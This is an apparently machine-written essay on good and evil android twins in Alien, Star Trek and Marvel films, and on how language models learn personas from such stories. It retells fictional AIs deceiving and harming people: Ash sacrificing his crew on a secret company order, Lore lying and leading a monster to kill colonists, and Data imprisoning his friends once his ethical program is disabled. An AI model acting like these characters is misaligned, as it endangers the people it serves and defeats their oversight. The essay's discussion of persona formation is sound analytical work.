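# Good androids and their malevolent twins in Star Trek, Alien and Marvel, and what a language model learns from them

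## The four pairs and how a language model learns from stories

An android is a machine in human form. Science fiction writers have often created androids in pairs of the same make, one good and one bad. *Star Trek* and Marvel's superhero films each developed one such pair at length, and the *Alien* films developed two. The writers did not all give the same reason why one android protects the people around it and the other harms them.

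Writing about these characters is now used to train language models, the programs behind AI assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. Language models learn to predict text from huge collections of it, which include a lot of film dialogue and many encyclopedia articles and fan pages. This raises the question of whether a model that learns from such a pair learns one character or the capacity for both.

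The table gives the pairs in the order in which the second android of each reached the screen.

| Good twin | Bad twin | Work and year | Shared origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop | Ash | *Alien* (1979) for Ash, *Aliens* (1986) for Bishop | The same general type of android, in the same job of science officer; Bishop is a later model |
| Data | Lore | *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, from 1987 for Data and 1988 for Lore | One maker, Noonien Soong, and one body and face |
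| Vision | Ultron | *Avengers: Age of Ultron* (2015) | Ultron makes Vision's body for his own use; both minds draw on the same gem, the Mind Stone |
| Walter | David | *Prometheus* (2012) for David, *Alien: Covenant* (2017) for both | One product line and one face; Walter is the revised model |

Here, two androids count as twins if they share a maker, a design, a body or the source of their minds, but behave differently. They don't need to have the same face. Brent Spiner plays both Data and Lore, and Michael Fassbender plays both David and Walter, so those pairs look alike. Ash and Bishop have different actors and faces, as do Ultron and Vision. Ultron and Vision both first appeared in Marvel's *Avengers* comics in 1968, long before their film.

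### Why twins

The evil twin is far older than the android. In the Zurvanite branch of Zoroastrianism, the good spirit Ahura Mazda and the destructive spirit Angra Mainyu are twins, and Angra Mainyu is evil by choice and not by nature. In the 1939 film *The Man in the Iron Mask*, Louis XIV is the wicked twin of the decent Philippe, and much of the difference between them comes from their upbringing. Audiences therefore look to choice or upbringing to explain why one human twin is evil.

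Androids add another possible explanation, that somebody built one twin differently. The reviewer at Caution Spoilers, a film site, called the good twin and evil twin trope "age old" but thought David and Walter gave it new force because androids "aren't supposed to have free will". If neither machine can choose, the difference between them should come from how they were made, and an engineer could find it. Because the two machines share a design and only one turns out well, whatever differs between them looks like the cause of its goodness, as in a controlled experiment.

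It only looks like the cause, though. Unlike an experimenter, a screenwriter has no reason to change one thing at a time. HuffPost's review of *Alien: Covenant* noted that Walter has short hair and an American accent, while David has "a menacing British timbre". Within the film, the accent separates the two as cleanly as any moral trait does, though nobody supposes it makes David dangerous. The twins also differ in age, experience and what people have asked of them. And viewers often hear explanations from a character with something to gain. According to *Lore (Star Trek)*, a page on the fan culture wiki Fanlore, Lore claimed that other people feared him out of envy because he was "too perfect".

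Five traits recur as explanations for why one twin is good. Each is a candidate for the mark of the good machine.

- Inhibitors are restrictions in an android's construction that stop it from doing certain things, whatever it wants.
- Humility is an android's readiness to accept that it may be wrong and that it does not stand above the humans around it.
- Loyalty is a commitment to particular people, or to an employer or a mission, that holds when keeping it is costly.
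- Lack of ambition is the absence of any wish to go beyond the work that the android's makers gave it, for instance by creating life or ruling others.
- Kind of emotion means which feelings an android has, if it has any, and how well it governs them.

These are different sorts of thing. An inhibitor works even on an android that wants to do harm, so a machine can behave well because of one without being good. Whether loyalty is good depends on who receives it, so a machine that is perfectly faithful to a bad employer is dangerous to be near. Humility and lack of ambition sound alike, but an android can have one without the other. It might want nothing for itself and still be certain that it knows what is best for everyone, or it might long to create something while doubting whether it should.

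### How prediction produces characters

A language model starts out knowing nothing. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, developers have it repeatedly predict what comes next in a vast body of text. Each time, the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual continuation a little more likely. *The persona selection model*, a short account for general readers from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the result to "an incredibly sophisticated autocomplete engine".

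Predicting text well is demanding. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), the longer post behind that account, gives the example of a page that begins with the question "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution. To continue the page correctly, a model needs some grasp of multiplication. Likewise, continuing a speech by Barack Obama takes a model of Obama, and continuing a quarrel on a web forum takes some sense of what each participant wants and how each of them writes. By the same reasoning, to continue a scene between Data and Lore, a model has to keep track of two androids who look identical and want opposite things.

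A persona is a character that a language model can simulate in this way, with its own traits and aims. Anthropic counts real people, fictional characters and "sci-fi robots" among personas. A persona is distinct from the program that produces it. Anthropic suggests discussing a persona's motives as one would discuss Hamlet's, which doesn't require believing that Hamlet exists.

A newly pretrained model has no style or allegiance of its own and continues whatever text it is given, whether a speech by Lore or a recipe. To make it act as an assistant, developers format the text as a dialogue between a user and a character named "Assistant" and have the model write the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues describe an early version from 2021, in which researchers placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant before the user's request. The examples made a helpful reply the most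 probable continuation without changing the model itself.

Post-training changes the model itself. Developers show it many such dialogues and adjust it so that helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies become more likely and harmful ones less so. They can also train for character. *Claude's Character* (Willison, 2024) quotes Anthropic on the "character training" it introduced with its Claude 3 models to bring out traits like curiosity and open-mindedness. The resulting persona, which users talk to, is the Assistant.

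Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly selects and refines a persona that the model can already simulate, rather than building one from nothing. They offer evidence for this theory but say they do not know how complete it is. If they are broadly right, android stories matter more to an assistant than their small share of the training text would suggest. One of the first things a model learns in post-training is that the Assistant is an AI, which gives it a reason to draw on what pretraining taught it about how AIs behave, including the examples of Data and Lore.

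### What the training text contains

Some film dialogue reaches language models through their training data, mostly as subtitles. The journalist Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic in November 2024 that a data set used to train AI models held the subtitles of about 53,000 films and 85,000 television episodes. Apple, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that had used it, according to The A.V. Club's *AI is training itself on Hollywood's subtitles more than its scripts*. Nieman Lab's *Thousands of documentaries are fueling AI models* (2025) identifies the set as OpenSubtitles. It includes every Best Picture nominee from 1950 to 2016. None of the films in the table was nominated for Best Picture, but the set is so large that it very likely includes them too.

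Subtitles omit most of what distinguishes twins on screen, including their faces and accents, and they seldom name the speaker. Grammar can still help distinguish them. During the filming of Lore's first episode, the writers of *The Next Generation* decided that Data could not use contractions, so that viewers could tell him from his brother. But this cue is unreliable, because Data continues to use contractions in the same episode.

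A large body of writing about the films fills in what the subtitles leave out. Wikipedia, which has plot summaries and character biographies, is "almost always included in pretraining corpora", according to *Paloma* (2023), a paper on measuring how well language models fit different kinds of text. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a large and widely used collection of web pages, and found both Wikipedia and news sites well represented, although the biggest single source was Google's patent site. Fan wikis are another source of writing about the films. *Cross-Domain Evaluation of POS Taggers* (2023), a study of software that labels parts of speech, took its test sentences from Fandom, a platform that hosts wikis about games and cinematic universes. According to the study, Fandom users write encyclopedic articles and mix in passages taken directly from the source, including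 character dialogue. Such an article can give a model an android's own words and a judgment of him within a few lines.

Writers often label these androids bluntly as good or evil. Fanlore's fact box lists Lore's occupation as "Evil Twin". The Mary Sue's *Data's Double* introduces him a little more cautiously, as the character "some consider to be Data's evil twin". HuffPost's review describes Walter as "the dutiful good" and David as his "malevolent twin". The British Film Institute's reviewer at first wrote "evil robot Fassbender" and "good robot Fassbender" instead of using their names.

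Labels like these make it easy for a model to learn which android is good and which is bad, probably easier than it is for someone watching *Alien* for the first time, who doesn't know that Ash is an android. The reasons are harder to learn. In a couple of sentences, Fanlore's summary of Lore's early life combines his advanced emotional programming, his growing instability and malevolence, and his belief that he was superior to the human colonists. These details involve two of the five candidate marks, emotion and humility, with little to indicate which one made him bad.

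Writing about these androids usually covers both twins. It is hard to describe Lore without describing Data, or to review *Covenant* and mention only one of Fassbender's parts, so a model that predicts such pages well has to represent both androids and the contrast between them. A model can also learn from fans who admire the bad twin. Fanlore lists more than a dozen fan magazines with stories, poems or art about Lore, the earliest from 1988. One ran a parody advice column, "Dear Lore", in which he answered readers' letters. Most of these magazines came out on paper, but fans also post Lore stories to online archives, where he can be a hero or a comic figure as well as a villain.

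### Capacity and disposition

For the scenes Data and Lore share in Lore's first episode, Spiner played one brother opposite a stand-in, then switched places and played the other. Rob Bowman, who directed the episode, thought the two came across as different people. Spiner could play both brothers without having the character of either. He has said that Lore was much easier to play because Lore was "more like me", but that remark was about acting and doesn't suggest that he is dangerous.

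The same distinction applies to language models. A model's capacity is what it can portray when asked, and its disposition is how it acts by default, when nobody has given it a part. Asking a model for a speech in Lore's voice tests its capacity, and a chilling speech shows that it can imitate the character. To test its disposition, a researcher would give it an ordinary task with some opportunity to deceive or do harm, and watch what it does. A model that behaves well in that test may still be able to write the speech.

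Training can affect either one, and the same words may teach different lessons depending on their context. Anthropic compares a child who learns to bully with one who learns to play a bully in a school play. A plot summary of Lore's crimes looks more like the play, since it presents them as the acts of a character, and usually as wrong. Only experiments can show whether a very large number of such summaries changes a model's default conduct.

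The comparison with an actor is imperfect. Spiner has a character of his own apart from the roles he plays, but Marks and colleagues leave open whether a language model has anything similar. The closest thing to its offstage conduct is the behaviour of the Assistant, and on their theory the Assistant is also a role, which post-training has made the usual choice. A model's disposition may therefore be less firmly fixed than a person's.

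A model that learns from these pairs almost certainly learns both characters, in the sense that it can portray either twin on request, because predicting the text about them requires it. Which twin the Assistant resembles when nobody has asked for either, and how hard that is to change, are separate questions.

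## Ash and Bishop, 1979 to 1992: company orders and behavioural inhibitors

Ridley Scott's *Alien* (1979) takes place mostly aboard the Nostromo, a commercial towing ship with a crew of seven. On the way home the ship's computer, Mother, wakes them early to investigate an unknown signal. Ash (Ian Holm), the science officer, joined the ship two days before it left port. His crewmates do not know that he is an android, or that the company they work for has given him a secret order. The producers David Giler and Walter Hill added the android, who was not in the original script.

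### Ash's order

Parker, an engineer, objects to the detour because the Nostromo is not a rescue ship. Ash replies at once that the crew's contract requires it and that anyone who refuses will lose all their pay. On the planetoid where the signal comes from, a parasite attaches to the face of Kane, a crewman. Ripley (Sigourney Weaver), the senior officer still aboard, follows the quarantine rules and refuses to let him in, but Ash opens the door.

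When Ash breaks quarantine to let Kane back on the ship, it looks like kindness. PopMatters' *An Android's Dream* observes that people in the *Alien* films regularly "violate quarantine to save a coworker", and that androids exploit this kind of trust better than anyone. Ash scans Kane's body but doesn't warn anyone about the creature growing inside him. When it bursts out of Kane's chest, still small and fairly easy to kill, Ash stops Parker from attacking it.

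After three of the crew have died, Ripley finds an order in Mother's files for Ash to bring the organism back for analysis. The order includes the words "All other considerations secondary. Crew expendable." Ash tries to choke her with a rolled-up magazine. Parker knocks Ash's head off, and the survivors see that Ash is a machine.

They reconnect the head and question it. In the Movie Mistakes transcript, Ash says he admires the creature's purity, because it survives "unclouded by conscience, remorse or delusions of morality". He does not plead when Parker asks Ripley to pull the plug.

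Ash is loyal and has no visible ambition. He pursues his employer's goal until it destroys him. Den of Geek's *Ian Holm's Ash is the Scariest Monster in Alien* describes him as an artificial intelligence that "works exactly the way its company intended". If the company had told him to get the crew home by any means, he would presumably have been just as thorough.

Obedience doesn't explain everything Ash does. The order allowed him to lose the crew, but it did not tell him to kill anyone, and he tries to kill Ripley with a rolled-up magazine. A Den of Geek essay describes real loathing in his stare when Ripley reprimands him for opening the door. It also notes that he runs on the spot, as if to keep warm, when nobody is watching, which makes it hard to tell which of his reactions are an act. His praise of the creature is clearer evidence of what he values, because by then he has lost and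 has little reason to pretend. He regards conscience as a defect, so he has no grounds for resisting an order to sacrifice six people.

The company's share of the blame is harder to establish. *Aliens* (Crofts, 2021), a law article that draws on film, starts from the premise that criminal law has difficulty holding corporations responsible because its doctrine centres on the individual human being. The company uses a similar gap in the sequel, when its representative, Carter Burke, tells people that the android on the Nostromo malfunctioned.

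### Bishop's answer

James Cameron's *Aliens* (1986) begins 57 years later. Ripley agrees to return to the planetoid with a unit of marines. Over a meal on their ship, the Sulaco, she discovers that the executive officer, Bishop (Lance Henriksen), is an android. Burke explains her alarm by mentioning the malfunction. Bishop asks whether it was an older model and, when told the model number, says those "always were a bit twitchy". He says it could never happen now, because his behavioural inhibitors make it impossible for him to "harm or, by omission of action, allow to be harmed, a human being". Ripley knocks a tray out of his hands and tells him to stay away from her.

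Bishop is paraphrasing Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer who set out Three Laws of Robotics in a 1942 story. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to ...". The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First, and the Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. Ash behaves like a robot that has the Second Law but not the First. Under Asimov's ranking, the First Law would have overridden an order that made the crew expendable.

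Bishop, however, says he is unable to harm a human, whereas Asimov's law forbids a robot to do so. He presents the inhibitor as a fact about his construction, like a limit on how far his arm can bend.

Bishop is also wrong to call Ash twitchy. Ash was following company orders, but Bishop has accepted the company's version, in which a faulty product killed people and engineers have since fixed the fault. A working inhibitor would still have stopped Ash, because it would block killing whether the cause was an order or a malfunction. But it would have to keep working in a machine owned by the company that gave the order.

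### The Bishop who left Ripley behind

Cameron's first version of Bishop was much less comforting. In *Alien II* (Giler, Hill and Cameron, 1983), a prose treatment for the sequel, Bishop stays in orbit while Ripley and the marines fight below. When the last survivors call for rescue, he tells them that the ship's computer has judged the risk of contaminating inhabited worlds too great and will not let him land. He explains that a human being could act on their own judgement but that he can't, then apologises and flies away.

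Ripley escapes in another craft and finds him waiting on the Sulaco. He says he is happy to have her aboard, now that the quarantine order no longer applies, and adds, "I just do what I'm told."

This Bishop harms nobody, and he may even be right, because the rule he obeys could protect far more people than the three he abandons. Ripley tried to enforce the same sort of rule at the Nostromo's door. The First Law's ban on allowing harm through inaction would not settle the matter, because staying away allows three people to die and landing may expose whole planets to the creatures.

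According to John L. Flynn's retrospective *"Aliens" (1986)*, Cameron decided that this android was too much like Ash. His first full screenplay, delivered in February 1985, introduced Burke, who took over the company's treachery and left Cameron free to rework Bishop. To make Bishop unlike Ash, Cameron added the inhibitor, made up a history of artificial intelligence in which newer models obey Asimov's laws, and gave Bishop several new scenes, including a crawl through a tunnel.

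### What the inhibitor explains

Bishop's first scene comes before anyone mentions inhibitors. He lays his hand over that of a marine, Hudson, and stabs a knife between their fingers at inhuman speed. In interviews collected on the *Aliens* page of the fan blog Alien Explorations, Henriksen recalls suggesting that they use Hudson's hand as well as Bishop's, because Bishop would never hurt him. On the second take he caught the finger of Bill Paxton, who played Hudson, and gave him a blood blister. In the story, only Bishop is cut, and his white blood shows Ripley that he is an android. Hudson has not agreed to the trick and is terrified, so the inhibitor evidently doesn't prevent Bishop from frightening people.

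A scene in the colony's laboratory shows a more serious gap: an android that cannot knowingly allow harm can still help a bad employer who hides his plan. Ripley wants the captured parasites destroyed, and Bishop replies that Burke has told him to keep them alive for the company's laboratories, the same assignment Ash had. Bishop seems to see no danger to anyone in storing specimens, so his inhibitor doesn't stop him. Burke later releases two of the parasites in the room where Ripley and a rescued girl, Newt, are sleeping.

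The survivors have about four hours before the colony's reactor explodes, by the estimate in h2g2's *Aliens*. Somebody has to crawl through a pipe to reach the communications dish and bring the second dropship down by remote control. Hudson proposes Bishop, and Bishop volunteers. He says he would prefer not to go, and adds, "I may be synthetic, but I'm not stupid."

The inhibitor explains this act well, because the others will die if he stays and he cannot allow that. Courage usually means going ahead when one could refuse, and Bishop couldn't refuse if he has described himself accurately. The joke shows that he understands the danger and would rather avoid it, which is part of courage, but the inhibitor may be what makes him go anyway.

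Bishop's behavioural inhibitors don't explain the way he responds when Hudson suggests that he should be the one to go. Henriksen called the suggestion his saddest moment in the film, and said that he played Bishop as hurt by it and forgiving it. Den of Geek's *Aliens* (2016), an appreciation of the character, also notes that Bishop is the only one who refuses to handle a gun. A ban on harming humans would not explain that refusal, because it would not stop him from shooting aliens.

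Bishop's return for Ripley takes more judgement. After he lands the dropship, Ripley tells the wounded marine Hicks not to let him leave and goes back into the reactor building to find Newt. When she comes out with the girl, the ship has gone. Ripley curses Bishop, and for a few seconds the film seems to be heading for the ending of the 1983 treatment. Then the ship rises beside the platform. Bishop later explains that the platform had become unstable and he had to circle.

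Bishop's inhibitor does not make clear whether he should wait or leave, because waiting puts Hicks at risk and leaving would kill Ripley and Newt. A machine that could not allow harm might freeze when every choice allows some. Bishop has to estimate how long he can stay near a reactor that is about to explode, and then keep to that estimate as conditions worsen. The inhibitor may drive him to look for the least harmful course, but finding it also takes skill and steadiness, which no prohibition could supply.

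Back on the Sulaco, the alien queen tears Bishop in half. Ripley opens an airlock to throw the queen into space, and as the air rushes out, Bishop, now a head, arms and chest, grabs Newt and holds on. The ban on allowing harm would require this too, as long as he could still move. A person who loved Newt would do the same, so viewers can't tell from the scene whether Bishop acts out of love or because of the ban.

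The ban on allowing harm therefore accounts for most of Bishop's heroism, since in the treatment, Bishop never attacks anyone but still flies away.

### Trust without inspection

Ripley has neither the access nor the expertise to check the inhibitor, so she has to rely on Bishop's word, and the company's assurances are unreliable. Before she joined the mission, she asked Burke whether they were going to destroy the creatures and not bring them back. He lied to her, saying "You have my word on it" in the exchange quoted at TV Tropes' *Aliens*. In the 1983 treatment, the mission's commander gives the reassurance about androids instead, saying that they have been in use for years and "haven't failed yet".

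Bishop cannot inspect himself either, and he knows about his inhibitors only because somebody told him. Henriksen recalled that Cameron had an idea for a further film, which was never made, in which Bishop realises that someone has tampered with his brain and constantly worries that he will do something dangerous. That worry would be reasonable in Aliens too.

Ripley comes to trust Bishop by watching him. On the Sulaco she tells him that he did okay, and he seems surprised and pleased. Good conduct alone is weak evidence, since Ash was a polite and competent colleague until his order required something else. Bishop's conduct is stronger evidence because he twice passed up a chance to save himself. He was alone at the dish with control of the only ship that could save anyone, and later he sat at its controls with the reactor about to explode.

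Bishop's return gives Ripley good reason to trust him, but it doesn't confirm his claim that an inhibitor makes him trustworthy, because an android who cared about her would also have come back.

### Good, or only safe

Bishop's word "impossible" supports the view that he is only safe. People don't usually praise someone for not doing something impossible. Cameron (1987) applied the same reasoning to the aliens when he answered readers' letters in the magazine Starlog. He wrote that the creatures are "just trying to make a living" and are no more to blame for their nature than a cobra is. If an alien deserves no blame for what its biology makes it do, it is hard to see why Bishop should get credit for what his inhibitor makes him do.

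But people readily call someone good who could never bring herself to hurt a child, and they don't think less of her for having no real choice. Her inability comes from what she cares about. Henriksen described Bishop in these terms, saying that he "would never hurt anybody" and had an "ultimate respect for anything living". Bishop studies a dead parasite with the same fascination Ash showed, but Ash envies the creature's lack of conscience, while Bishop, in Henriksen's reading, is fascinated by it as a form of life.

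The disagreement is about whether the inhibitor expresses what Bishop wants or overrides it. In the treatment, his wishes differ from his programming. He says he is sorry to leave and glad that Ripley survived, but neither feeling changes what he does. In *Aliens*, apart from his reluctance to enter the pipe, he appears to want just what the inhibitor would make him do. One could find out by removing the inhibitor and watching how he behaves, as *Star Trek* later did with Data's ethical program.

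Evidence that Bishop is good therefore has to come from behaviour the inhibitor doesn't control, such as his patience with people who despise him. That patience is real but modest evidence. The marines at the table only needed him to be safe, which he would be if the inhibitor worked.

### The face in *Alien 3*

In *Alien 3* (1992), directed by David Fincher, Ripley crashes on a prison planet. Hicks and Newt die, and the prisoners throw what is left of Bishop on a rubbish heap. Ripley retrieves him and wires him up so that he can read the ship's flight recorder. The scene closely repeats the questioning of Ash, with Ripley asking a ruined android about an alien and the company. Bishop truthfully tells her that an alien was on board and that the company knows.

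Bishop then asks Ripley to disconnect him. He says that he could be repaired but would never be top of the line again, and that he would rather be nothing. Ripley does as he asks. The request fits badly with Asimov's Third Law, which would require him to preserve himself unless a human needed him to do otherwise. *Alien 3* had different writers, who may not have considered the point. The inhibitor he described protects only humans, though, so he can still choose to end his own life. He also shows some pride here, which had not been obvious in him before.

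The company then sends a man with Bishop's face, also played by Henriksen. Fanbase Press describes him as the company's attempt to show Ripley a "friendly face", although armed commandos come with him. He says he designed the android, and he promises Ripley that surgeons will remove the alien embryo she is carrying and that the company will destroy it. When a prison officer hits him over the head, he shouts that he is not a droid, and his blood is red.

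When persuasion fails, Michael Bishop gives his real reason for wanting the creature. BreezeWiki's *Michael Bishop* quotes his plea, "Think of all we could learn from it!" He designed an android that cannot harm people, yet he wants the same kind of specimen that Ash killed for. Ripley had learned to trust the android, which has the same face as its designer, by watching what it did. She refuses the designer and lets herself fall into the prison's furnace with the creature still inside her.

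## Data and Lore, 1988 to 1994: emotion and the ethical program

*Star Trek: The Next Generation* follows the crew of the starship Enterprise under Captain Jean-Luc Picard. Data, the ship's second officer, is an android who has no emotions and would like to be more human. The writers first planned a romance between Data and a female android built for dangerous jobs, but Brent Spiner, who plays Data, suggested an evil twin instead, who became Lore. In one version of the story, aliens had built Data. The finished script gave both androids a human maker, Noonien Soong, who could explain why one of them went wrong. Over the next five years, the series offered several conflicting explanations.

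### "Datalore": too human

In "Datalore" (1988), the Enterprise visits the site of a vanished colony where another starship once found Data. The crew find a second android, Lore, in pieces and assemble him. Lore is charming and eager to help. Worf, a bridge officer, asks whether Data was ever so anxious to please, and Data replies that Lore is "superior in that desire", according to the transcript in ChrisLundquist's *tng json* collection on GitHub. Lore says he enjoys pleasing humans because his design is so human. Data answers that many things are important, "Some more than others."

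Lore's eagerness is an act. He pretends to know less than he does, and he praises the teenager Wesley Crusher to his face but dismisses him in private as "A child!" Lore is much more agreeable than Data, so an agreeable manner doesn't show which twin is good.

Lore first claims to be an improved model built after Data. When Data challenges him, he admits that he came first. He then says Soong made him "so completely human" that the colonists envied him and petitioned for "a more comfortable, less perfect android", meaning Data. This account flatters Lore, who has just admitted to lying.

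Lore is more believable a few scenes later, when he has drugged Data and no longer needs to deceive him. He toasts Soong for giving him "the full richness of human needs and ambitions". He also reveals that he led the Crystalline Entity, which feeds on living things, to the colonists, and that he plans to give it the Enterprise's crew too.

By his own account, Lore differs from Data in being more human. That can't be the whole explanation, because the humans on the Enterprise also have needs and ambitions, and they don't help a monster kill their neighbours. Green (2007), reviewing the episode for the fan site TrekToday, found Lore's motives and goals unclear. At the end, Picard asks his first officer, Riker, whether Data is more human or less human than they want. Riker says he only wishes they were all "as well balanced". His answer suggests that the difference lies in how an android's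 qualities fit together.

### "Brothers": emotion entangled with ambition

Soong appears in "Brothers" (1990), in which Spiner plays Soong and both androids (Licklider, 2026). Soong summons Data with a signal that activates a hidden part of his programming. Data takes control of the Enterprise, seals off its functions and locks Picard out of the computer.

Doux Reviews (2016) comments that Data meets no real challenge when he hijacks the ship, and that without his "innate goodness" he could be very dangerous to everyone around him. But Soong had built a way around that goodness, and nothing suggests that Data had lost it.

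The signal also brings Lore, whom Soong did not expect. Soong rejects Lore's claim that the colonists envied him and says they "were afraid of you". He tells Data that the brothers are "virtually identical, except for a bit of programming". Soong says basic emotions had seemed almost simple compared with the rest of Lore's complicated design, but in Lore "the emotion turned, and twisted, became entangled with ambition."

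That sentence contains two of the candidate marks, kind of emotion and lack of ambition, and Soong doesn't separate them. The chip he has spent years making to give Data simple feelings is more informative, because he would hardly have made it if he thought emotion alone had made Lore dangerous. He seems to believe that Lore's feelings were too complex, or poorly integrated with his other drives, and that simpler feelings would be safe.

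Nobody gets to test this on Data. According to Reactor's *Star Trek* (2012), a series of episode reviews, Lore overpowers Data and swaps clothes with him, so Soong mistakenly installs the chip in Lore, who then bursts into a comic song. Lore kills Soong and leaves with the chip. TV Tropes describes the chip as turning an already unstable Lore into a full-blown psychopath. The chip may have made him worse, but he had betrayed a colony long before he got it.

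Soong also misjudges his androids. He thinks Lore now understands why he had to act as he did, and he hopes that emotions will teach Data to be more trusting. Data, who has no emotions, rightly doubts Lore's sincerity. He insists twice that he is "not less perfect than Lore", which sounds much like hurt pride.

### "Descent": two changes at once

The two-part story "Descent" (1993) comes closest to an experiment. Data is fighting the Borg, a race of part-machine beings who normally share one mind, when he becomes angry for the first time. He kills one with his hands and finds that it feels good. *Evil Doctor, Ethical Android* (Grech, Scerri and Zammit, 2017) quotes his admission that it would be "unethical to take pleasure from another being's death".

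Data's friend Geordi La Forge, the chief engineer, examines him and finds nothing wrong. Data tries to produce other emotions and fails. According to the TV Tropes summary, Troi, the ship's counsellor, tells him that no emotion is good or bad in itself.

The anger comes from Lore, who is transmitting his emotions to Data. Lore has become the leader of a group of Borg who lost contact with the shared mind. He also disables Data's ethical program, the software that supplies Data's moral judgement. Data leaves the Enterprise and joins him.

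Picard, Troi and La Forge go after Data, and he locks them up. According to Memory Alpha, a fan-written *Star Trek* encyclopedia, Data takes the visor that La Forge needs to see and prepares to replace part of La Forge's brain with an artificial network. The procedure has already left Borg test subjects with severe brain damage. Data describes his wish to become human as misguided and tells his friends, "I am not your puppet anymore!"

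The prisoners adapt a part stolen from a Borg guard to send out a pulse that resets the ethical program. Data makes an excuse to delay the operation. When Lore orders him to kill Picard, he refuses. The encyclopedia entry *Ethical subroutine* adds that Data still felt only negative emotions after the reset, but could once again choose whether to act on them.

| Stage | Feelings from Lore | Ethical program | What Data does |
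|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary service | None | On | Protects his crewmates |
| First fight with the Borg | Anger | Apparently on | Kills an attacker and is troubled that he enjoyed it |
| Lore's base | Anger and bitterness | Off | Imprisons his friends and prepares to operate on La Forge |
| After the pulse | Anger and bitterness | On | Spares La Forge, refuses to kill Picard and stops Lore |

Data has the same hostile feelings at Lore's base and after the pulse, but his conduct changes when his ethical program comes back. The program can restrain those feelings, at least in Data. This makes it harder to blame emotion alone for Lore's crimes, because Data can feel the emotions Lore sends him and still refuse to murder anyone.

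We never see Data without both feelings and an ethical program at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the anger contributed. The feelings he got from Lore clearly gave him a motive. They made him resent his friends, and he came to crave more of these feelings, begging Lore, "Yes please, I want more!" Without them, he might have had no reason to hurt La Forge, even with the program off. But Ash showed no such craving aboard the Nostromo and needed only an order. Lore might also have persuaded a perfectly calm Data that the operation was useful.

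Other things changed along with the settings. Lore was talking to Data throughout, and as the ethical program returned, Picard and La Forge were arguing with him. In the dialogue Grech and colleagues quote, Picard asks how actions that Data's program tells him are wrong can "lead to a greater good". Evidently Data still thought in moral terms. He believed he was serving a good cause, but he had lost any resistance to doing terrible things for it.

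Lore sent Data only hostile feelings, so "Descent" gives no evidence about affection or joy. Brannon Braga, one of the series' writers, thought the second part spent too little time on Data's "strange, warped, addicting, dark emotions".

In the closing lines of *Descent, Part II*, as quoted on IMDb, Data says he is pleased that the emotion chip was damaged, and he blames emotions for what he did. His recovery gave him better reason to blame the missing ethical program.

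### A conscience with a switch

"Descent" implies that a change of settings can turn the good twin into the bad one. Lore altered two of Data's settings from a distance, and Data was soon preparing to cut into his best friend's brain. Lore didn't have to corrupt him over years or find a hidden weakness in his character.

Data's goodness could still have been his own. When a brain injury destroys someone's conscience, we don't conclude that their earlier kindness was fake. Data's case is worse, though, because someone else can remove his conscience deliberately without his noticing. He thinks he has finally stopped being a puppet just when Lore is controlling him most closely. He would normally use his moral judgement to recognise that something had gone wrong, but Lore has switched it off.

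Data's ethical program gives him a judgement about what is right, but he still has to act on it. It is not an inhibitor like Bishop's, and with it running Data can kill in combat, lie to Lore and shoot him.

Grech and colleagues therefore have good reason to read the "ethical subroutines" of *Star Trek* as the machine equivalent of a conscience. Their other example is the Doctor, a holographic physician in *Star Trek: Voyager*. In "Latent Image" (1999), two patients have the same chance of survival and he has time to save only one. He chooses his friend, then can't stop going over the decision. The ship's captain, Kathryn Janeway, eventually has his memories of it erased because he can no longer work. His distress after the choice is much closer to guilt than to anything a simple list of forbidden acts would produce.

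The comparison with Asimov's laws is less convincing. Grech and colleagues argue that Lore made Data unable to follow the laws by disabling his ethical program, but nobody in "Descent" describes the program as a fixed ranking of duties like Asimov's.

Grech and colleagues conclude that powerful machines will need ethical subroutines, and they recognise the danger of tampering. Their own examples show how fragile such a safeguard can be. In "Equinox" (1999), the crew of another ship delete the Doctor's ethical subroutines, and he tries to force information out of a crewmate, whatever the harm to her. After the subroutines are restored, he complains that someone need only "flick a switch to turn me into Mister Hyde". If a machine behaves well only because of one removable program, its safety depends on who can access that program.

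They also suggest that Lore released Data's Shadow, the psychologist Carl Jung's name for the parts of a mind that a person doesn't acknowledge. On this reading, the cruelty was already in Data. That seems doubtful, since the hostile feelings came from Lore. Data did already have the strength, the technical skill and the ability to justify his actions that let him act on such feelings. The same abilities make him a good officer, but in "Descent" he became disposed to use them differently.

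### Did Lore have an ethical program?

Grech and colleagues state that Lore had trouble adapting to the ethical subroutines Soong wrote for him, which led Soong to start work on Data. Their account suggests that Lore is not simply Data with the program missing, although Doux Reviews had earlier described him as a perfectly identical version of Data without the morality to keep him in check.

Kunnari (2020) disagrees in *Lore's Moral Patiency and Agency in Star Trek*, a bachelor's thesis from Tampere University. Kunnari writes that the series explicitly gives Data an ethical program but never discusses whether Lore has one. Soong's explanation in "Brothers" supports this. He mentions emotion, ambition and instability, and describes the remaining difference only as "a bit of programming". A missing or faulty conscience would explain Lore very well, but Soong never says that this was the fault.

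"Inheritance", broadcast two months after the end of "Descent", introduces Juliana, Soong's former wife and a witness to his laboratory work, who presents herself as Data's mother. Eruditorum Press' *What Are We?* defends this addition to Data's history against critics who found it far-fetched.

Juliana confesses that when she and Soong fled the colony, she persuaded him to leave Data behind because she feared he would turn out like Lore. She was one of the people who knew the two androids best, but she evidently wasn't convinced that Data was safe, even though she knew how Soong had built him and that Data had no emotions.

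Juliana then turns out to be an android. Soong built her after his wife died and gave her his wife's memories, and she doesn't know she isn't human. She has a full range of feelings and is no danger to anyone, so Soong did eventually make an emotional android who didn't become another Lore. Juliana is also strong evidence against Lore's first explanation, that he was too human, because she is humanlike enough to believe she is human.

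### Programmed or learned

Data may owe his goodness less to Soong's programming than to the people he has lived with. In "Datalore", when Lore asks whether he will soon have a uniform, Data explains that he earned his own through four years at Starfleet Academy, three as an ensign and ten or twelve in the lieutenant grades. Lore calls this "a system designed to compensate for limited human ability." Data had spent at least 17 years working with people who relied on him.

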